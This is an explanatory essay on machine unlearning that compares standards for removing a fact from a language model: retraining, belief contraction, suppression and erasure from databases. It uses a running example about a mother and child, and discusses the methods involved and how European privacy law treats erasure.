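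A developer who also wanted to remove the supporting facts would have to filter many short statements out of otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing individual stretches of text instead of whole documents, with the aim of producing a model that learned little medicine but kept related subjects such as biology. The results suggest that models learn effectively from short passages inside longer documents, so a document filter that caught every such passage would also discard a large amount of harmless text. It would, for example, discard a whole long article to remove one sentence about Camila's marriage.

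Filtered knowledge can also return quickly. *DETER* (2026) compared filtering medical text with *suppression*, which trains the model against such text during pretraining. In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, the filtered version needed fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The suppressed version needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, but still few compared with pretraining. Both methods rely on a classifier to identify medical text, and the model trains as usual on any medical document the classifier misses.

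Filtering works better for hazardous subjects, which developers can name before training starts, than for personal requests. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri point out that one celebrity may want a model to forget the family details on their Wikipedia page while another is happy for it to keep them, and that developers can't predict which celebrities will object. If Camila asks only after the model is in use, filtering out the facts about her marriage and Wyatt's father would mean retraining the model from scratch.

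## Rival standards of what removal means

Retraining from scratch is the most thorough way to remove a document's influence, but it can leave the target in place. Suppose a model learned about the Flores family from three documents:

- A birth announcement names Wyatt as Camila's child.
- A wedding notice names Xavier as her husband.
- A school newsletter names Xavier as Wyatt's father.

Camila asks for the birth announcement to be deleted, and the developer trains a new model on everything else. The usual standard in machine unlearning is that the model should behave as if it had never been trained on the forget set, and the new model meets it exactly. But the model can still answer questions about the marriage and the father, so anyone who asks about both can work out that Wyatt is her child. By the standard of contraction theory, the developer hasn't removed the fact.

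A second developer keeps the old model and removes both the target and the name of Wyatt's father from it. The retained facts no longer imply the target, so the contraction succeeds. The edited model fails the usual standard, because a model trained without the announcement would still produce the father's name from the newsletter, which nobody asked to delete.

Neither developer has made a technical mistake. They are aiming at different things, and there are other things they could aim at:

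| What the developer does | Model doesn't state the target | Model matches one retrained without the announcement | Target doesn't follow | Nothing about Camila remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the answer with a filter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Retrains without the announcement | Not guaranteed | Yes | No | No |
| Removes the target and the father | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Removes everything about Camila | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

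### Retraining as the reference point

In their position paper on the term "machine unlearning", Yoon and colleagues define the retraining standard precisely. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training from scratch on D \ F. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different models. Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, and most research accepts an approximation:

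distance(unlearned models, models trained on D \ F) ≤ τ

Here τ is a tolerance, and the distance can compare the models' weights or their behaviour.

A model can fail this test by forgetting too much. A retrained model may still give partly correct answers to questions about the forget set. A model that refuses all such questions can therefore behave quite differently from the retrained one, even if it gets a perfect score on many benchmarks.

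The retraining standard can also require losses that contraction doesn't. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a company trains a model on another model's worked solutions to math problems without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Making it forget each solution would leave the new skill intact. But if a model trained without the solutions would lack that skill, the retraining standard requires the unlearned model to lack it too.

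The two standards agree in one kind of case. For an ideal learner that knows exactly the facts its documents state, retraining without F removes the facts that appear only in F. If those facts form a minimal cut through the kernels, the result is also a minimal contraction. In the Flores case, F would have to contain the birth announcement and either the newsletter or the wedding notice. A developer can accept the retraining standard and still unlearn the target deeply by using contraction theory to decide which documents to add to the forget set. But the newsletter probably contains a lot of other information, and adding it would make the model lose that too.

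### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for attempts to match a retrained model. They think other goals, such as refusing harmful requests or removing all knowledge of a person, are often worthwhile but need other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment. They complain that researchers cite legal duties to delete data as their motive, then report only that the model stopped answering certain questions.

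They see deep unlearning as a policy about what a model may reveal. They argue that anyone using methods based on knowledge graphs or closures has to choose how far a removal should spread, and that the training data don't settle this. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, should it also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? Contraction theory supports their argument, since its postulates usually permit many results. By contrast, once F is fixed, there is a fact about how a retrained model would behave, even if retraining is too expensive to carry out.

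But someone has to decide what F contains, and that also requires a policy. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, ask what a developer should delete to remove Spiderman from an image generator. Deleting only the copyrighted pictures would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, but deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would be absurd. It is similarly unclear whether a request to remove photographs of one person covers family pictures and pictures where the person is in the background.

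Yoon and colleagues accept that a forget set can be hard to specify but say this isn't the core issue. It is the core issue for Camila, because the choice of documents decides whether people can still infer who her child is. Yoon and colleagues also accept that a retrained model may repeat the deleted information if a duplicate or paraphrase remains elsewhere in the data, and they consider this correct behaviour because the model is allowed to use that data. By the same reasoning, it is allowed to use the wedding notice and the newsletter.

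They would keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term if researchers add a qualifier and tie it to a definite guarantee. That seems the better solution, since the word is already widely used and the missing guarantee causes most of the confusion. Where retraining is too expensive, they suggest comparing the model with a stated substitute for the retrained one, such as a copy saved before training on F.

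### Restoring what the model knew before

Retraining is most attractive as a reference point when the unwanted documents are wrong. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,051 facts about 50 real people and other entities. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions of some of these facts, for example that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. They trained Llama 3 8B on the passages, applied unlearning methods to remove their effect, and checked whether the model returned to its original answers.

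Gradient ascent removed the false answers but did not restore the true ones, and sometimes damaged the model's remaining knowledge of the same people. NPO restored the original answers in most cases. Restoration worked better for facts the model had originally been confident about, and worse when the passages mixed the false facts with a lot of unrelated text.

A contraction can't restore the correct belief. If the corrupted model believes that Mandela was born in the United States, giving up that belief leaves it with no view about his birthplace. Concluding that he was born in South Africa would add a belief the corrupted model didn't hold, which the Inclusion postulate forbids. The unlearning methods did not receive the correct facts, so the true answers had probably survived in the weights, masked by the false ones. Masked information, which was a danger in the relearning experiments,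 makes the repair possible here.

Restoration helps Camila less. If the model learned about the marriage and the father before it saw the birth announcement, its earlier state already implied the target, so returning to that state leaves her no better off.

### Correcting the prediction

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, apply the retraining idea to each answer separately. For a question q and a possible answer y, they want the unlearned model to give y the probability p_R(y|q) that a model trained only on the retained data would give it.

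Suppose the original model is 95% sure that Camila's child is Wyatt, and a model trained without the birth announcement would be 60% sure because of the other two documents. A method that forces the probability down to 5% has gone too far by this standard. Cong and colleagues prove a general bound. If the retained data support a set of answers with probability ρ, and unlearning pushes the probability of that set down to α or less, then

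distance ≥ ρ − α

where the distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. The proof is short, because the suppressed set already shows a gap of that size. In the example, the error is at least 0.55.

Choosing how much to suppress poses what has been called the *suppression-scope dilemma*. If a developer suppresses only the exact answer, the model can still paraphrase it, but suppressing everything similar also removes answers that the retained data support.

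Their method, EASE, tries to estimate how much the forget set contributed to each answer and subtract only that. It trains two small assistant models. One learns the forget set together with the retained examples most similar to it, and the other learns only those similar retained examples. As the main model writes, EASE adjusts its score for each possible next word:

new score = original score − β⁻ · (score from the first assistant) + β⁺ · (score from the second)

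where β⁻ and β⁺ are positive constants. The subtraction removes support for everything near the forget set, and the addition restores the part that the retained data justify. On TOFU's fictitious authors, EASE had the best overall score in five of six main settings. On questions that mixed forgotten and retained information, it leaked 22.2% less than ULD, an earlier method that also adjusts a model's scores.

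This is a sensible goal if the developer may use the retained data for any purpose. For deep unlearning, though, the remaining 60% is the failure. Cong and colleagues treat it as retained evidence worth preserving, but Camila would consider it a leak. EASE also has a practical weakness, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and corrects the scores as the model runs. Anyone who has the weights can leave the correction out.

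### Is it enough not to answer?

A developer might reply that all of this is too elaborate, since information does no harm if users can't extract it. Bogen and colleagues distinguish *removal*, which eliminates the influence of training data, from *suppression*, which makes unwanted outputs less likely. Suppression costs far less than retraining and can deal with content that no single document contains. They think suppression is often what interested parties really care about.

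The standard that removal need only make information harder to find has a loose legal precedent. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google had to remove certain links from the results of searches for a person's name in all EU versions of its search engine. Google did not have to delete the underlying information, and the court accepted measures that "seriously discourage" people from finding the links.

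A filter has to recognise what it blocks, so the system as a whole keeps the information even if the model has lost it. A company that publishes its model's weights can't make anyone else run the filter. A filter that checks each answer separately is also badly suited to implied facts, because it could block "Camila's child is Wyatt" but let through the names of her husband and Wyatt's father, neither of which reveals the fact by itself. Bogen and colleagues make the general point that nobody can control what people do with harmless outputs after receiving them.

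### Forgetting a whole subject

Researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that stores information as logical statements, use "forgetting" for something more drastic than contraction. To forget a basic statement, or *atom*, is to remove all information about it, including any information that it is false. *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) traces the definition to the logician George Boole. If ψ is everything one knows, then forgetting b leaves

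ψ[b/true] ∨ ψ[b/false]

To forget a variable b in a formula ψ, one replaces b with "true" in one copy of ψ and with "false" in another, then keeps only what follows from both copies. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) describes the result as the strongest consequence of ψ that is independent of b.

Suppose someone believes only that a or b is true. Contraction by b keeps this belief, because the person never believed b. Forgetting b removes the belief, because "a or b" is true whenever b is.

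In the smaller Flores case, the person believes both a (Wyatt's father is Xavier) and the target b, so ψ is a∧b. Substituting "true" for b gives a, and substituting "false" gives a contradiction, so forgetting b leaves a. Forgetting has only one possible result, while contraction had three. It drops the family rule because the rule mentions b, but keeps the name of Wyatt's father.

That makes it a poor safeguard when everyone knows the rule and can supply it. To protect Camila this way, the developer would have to forget every atom that mentions her. This is close to the node and edge unlearning of Yamashita and colleagues, and likewise suits a person who wants to disappear from the model entirely. For anything less well defined than a person, it is hard to decide where the subject ends, which is the Spiderman problem.

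*Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States* (2021) reports that extending this kind of forgetting from atoms to whole statements produced trivial operations, which supports the view that forgetting and contraction are essentially different. Baader and Wassermann nevertheless fit both into one framework by changing only the goal: the result must not imply the target for contraction, and must not mention certain atoms for forgetting. In their framework, any weaker version of an acceptable result is also acceptable. The retraining standard can't fit this pattern, because a model with less knowledge than the retrained one also fails the standard.

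### When a request should fail

Deep unlearning can require removing supporting facts that everybody should know. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. If such a formula is the target, the Success postulate still requires removing it, so some of the chemistry would have to be removed too.

Fermé and Hansson introduced *shielded contraction* in 2001 for beliefs that a person won't give up. It adds a set R of retractable sentences, those the person is willing to lose:

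K∼p = K÷p if p is in R, and K∼p = K otherwise.

Shielded contraction either removes p properly or changes nothing. *Shielded base contraction* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2018) extends it to belief bases and discusses which conditions R, the set of retractable sentences, should meet. Two of these conditions matter most here. If neither p nor q is retractable, "p and q" isn't either. If p isn't retractable, nothing that follows from p is.

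*Weak-Ensconcement for Shielded Base Contraction* (Mercado, Grimaldi and Rodriguez, 2023) gives the example of a robot that believes it must not injure humans and that Alex is a human. Together, these beliefs imply that it must not injure Alex. A user tells the robot to attack Alex, which would require it to drop this implied belief. Both original beliefs are protected, so their consequence is protected too, and the robot keeps all three.

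A developer can make a model unlearn the target and keep every protected fact if each kernel for the target contains at least one unprotected fact, because removing that fact breaks the kernel. If some kernel consists entirely of protected facts, the request has to fail. The fixed family rules of Wu and colleagues are already a limited form of this approach.

Suppose Camila is a mayor and the developer protects the fact of her marriage because it is public record. The developer can still remove the name of Wyatt's father. But if Wyatt is a famous footballer whose father is equally well known, both facts are protected and the developer can't remove the target fact.

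In that case shielded contraction leaves everything unchanged, including the model's direct knowledge of the target. This is needlessly rigid. The developer could still delete the direct statement, so that people at least have to combine the two facts themselves, as long as Camila hears that the conclusion still follows.

The larger danger is that developers will protect whatever is hard to remove. In shielded contraction, the believer determines R, and a company that draws up its own list of protected facts has a strong incentive to make it long. It would be safer to settle the list before removal requests arrive and to publish a reason for each kind of protected fact.

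### Erasure in databases

Database researchers have worked on the same problem in systems where the records and many of their dependencies are explicit. In *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025) propose that after a deletion, nobody should be able to infer more about the deleted value than they could before it was first stored.

In one example, everyone who lives in Irvine has the area code 714 or 949. Alice enters her area code, 949, in her record and then her city, Irvine. If she later deletes the area code, the city still narrows it down to two possibilities, which wasn't possible before she entered the area code. The city must therefore be deleted too, unless it was in the record before the area code.

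Neither main standard gives this result. Retraining without the area code would keep the city in both cases. Contraction would also keep it, because the city doesn't imply which of the two codes is hers.

The proposal is an attractive compromise because a person can undo whatever storing the fact made possible but can't demand more. On five datasets, it required few extra deletions per value on average. But it transfers badly to language models. Developers usually shuffle their training documents, so the order in which the model saw the wedding notice and the birth announcement is arbitrary, and that order makes no difference to Camila's privacy.

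A later paper, *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026), describes a leak that contraction theory does not account for. An employee asks a company to delete her salary band. Her team and job title together predict the band, so the system deletes those too. But if the prediction works only for band 3 and above, anyone who notices that her team and title are missing can infer that her band is 3 or higher.

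The same could happen with a model. Suppose it can name the father of every child in Wyatt's class except Wyatt. The gap suggests that someone asked for a removal and that his father had something to do with it. Comparing the model with an earlier version would make the gap easier to see. Under contraction theory, only what the remaining beliefs imply matters, so a conspicuous gap is no different from any other.

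Chakraborty and colleagues suggest limiting how much the remaining data and the pattern of deletions can together change an observer's beliefs. This limit depends only on what the developer can control, whereas a fixed limit on how likely the target may be can be impossible to meet because of what the observer already knows, as in the example of the chief executive. Like deep unlearning, though, this approach covers only known dependencies, and they recommend reporting the rest as a residual risk. They add that erasure needs maintenance, because new data can turn a weak clue into a strong one.

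### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR sets out the right to erasure and its exceptions, but how it applies to trained models is still under discussion. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) reads it as requiring a deletion that is "permanent and deep", with effects that spread through the dependencies in the data. This standard is close to deep unlearning, but it is researchers' interpretation of the law. Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) find that some regulations are vague about inference, while others require that nobody can reconstruct deleted data "in an intelligible form".

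*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) instead defines deletion as having the same effect as if the person had never sent the data, and notes that dependencies between pieces of data can make this impossible for a company to achieve. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) separates two aims of deletion, confidentiality and control. Deletion as confidentiality is stricter, but its definition doesn't allow for a person who talks freely to others about their data, while deletion as control does. For example, Camila may reasonably want a company to stop using the fact of who her child is, even though her neighbours know it.

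According to Bogen and colleagues, California's regulators treat an inference about a consumer as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile. If a company had its model work out that Wyatt is Camila's child and saved this in her customer file, she could have the entry deleted. If the model were only able to work it out, Bogen and colleagues think suppression may be more appropriate.

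European regulators have been pragmatic so far. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, addresses personal data in AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion confirms that those authorities can order the erasure of data that a company processed unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. France's authority, the CNIL, accepts in *AI and GDPR* that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may justify refusing a request. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that developers can retrain periodically to handle many requests together. Where retraining would be disproportionate, they should use strong output filters, preferably general rules against producing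 personal data instead of a blacklist of the people who complained, which would also record what those people wanted removed.

These refusals resemble shielded contraction, which protects beliefs because they are worth keeping. But the CNIL's exception can apply just because removal is too hard, so a refusal that is acceptable today could become unlawful if removal methods improve.

### Choosing a standard for the purpose

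When someone wants a fact kept private, removal should be judged by what an outsider could still work out. Other people object that a company used their data without consent. Bogen and colleagues note that inferences from properly obtained data may then be no problem, and retraining without the person's data is enough. A developer should find out which complaint Camila has, because only the first may require removing a fact from the school newsletter.

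Deep unlearning is the wrong standard for copyright. In the United States, copyright protects the expression in a work, not the facts or ideas in it. A newspaper can object if a model reproduces its article, but it has no claim on everything from which a reader could infer the same news. Retraining without the article is the natural reference point if the newspaper objects to the copying involved in training, but it may not help if the complaint is about what the model produces. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because people had shared their own photographs of the character. Preventing that requires suppression, and there is no formula a filter could use to identify which pictures a court would find too similar.

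For dangerous knowledge, the origin of the information hardly matters. A model that works out a hazardous procedure from permitted textbooks is as dangerous as one that read it in a forbidden manual, so matching a model retrained without the manual proves little. The outsider test fits better, provided it protects general science and lets developers remove the specialised steps. If the protected science alone implies the procedure, removal has to fail, and developers have to rely on filters and access controls. Even successful removal has limits. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who has a recipe for a toxic molecule and lacks only one reaction, which is harmless in itself and so would not be on any list of dangerous targets.

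When the goal is to correct an error, which theories of belief change call revision, the truth should be allowed to return. If a model learned from a hoax that Wyatt's mother is someone else, Camila may want it to give the true answer again, and a model that gives no answer is only half repaired. The developer should compare it with a model that never saw the hoax, or teach it the right answer if that is known.
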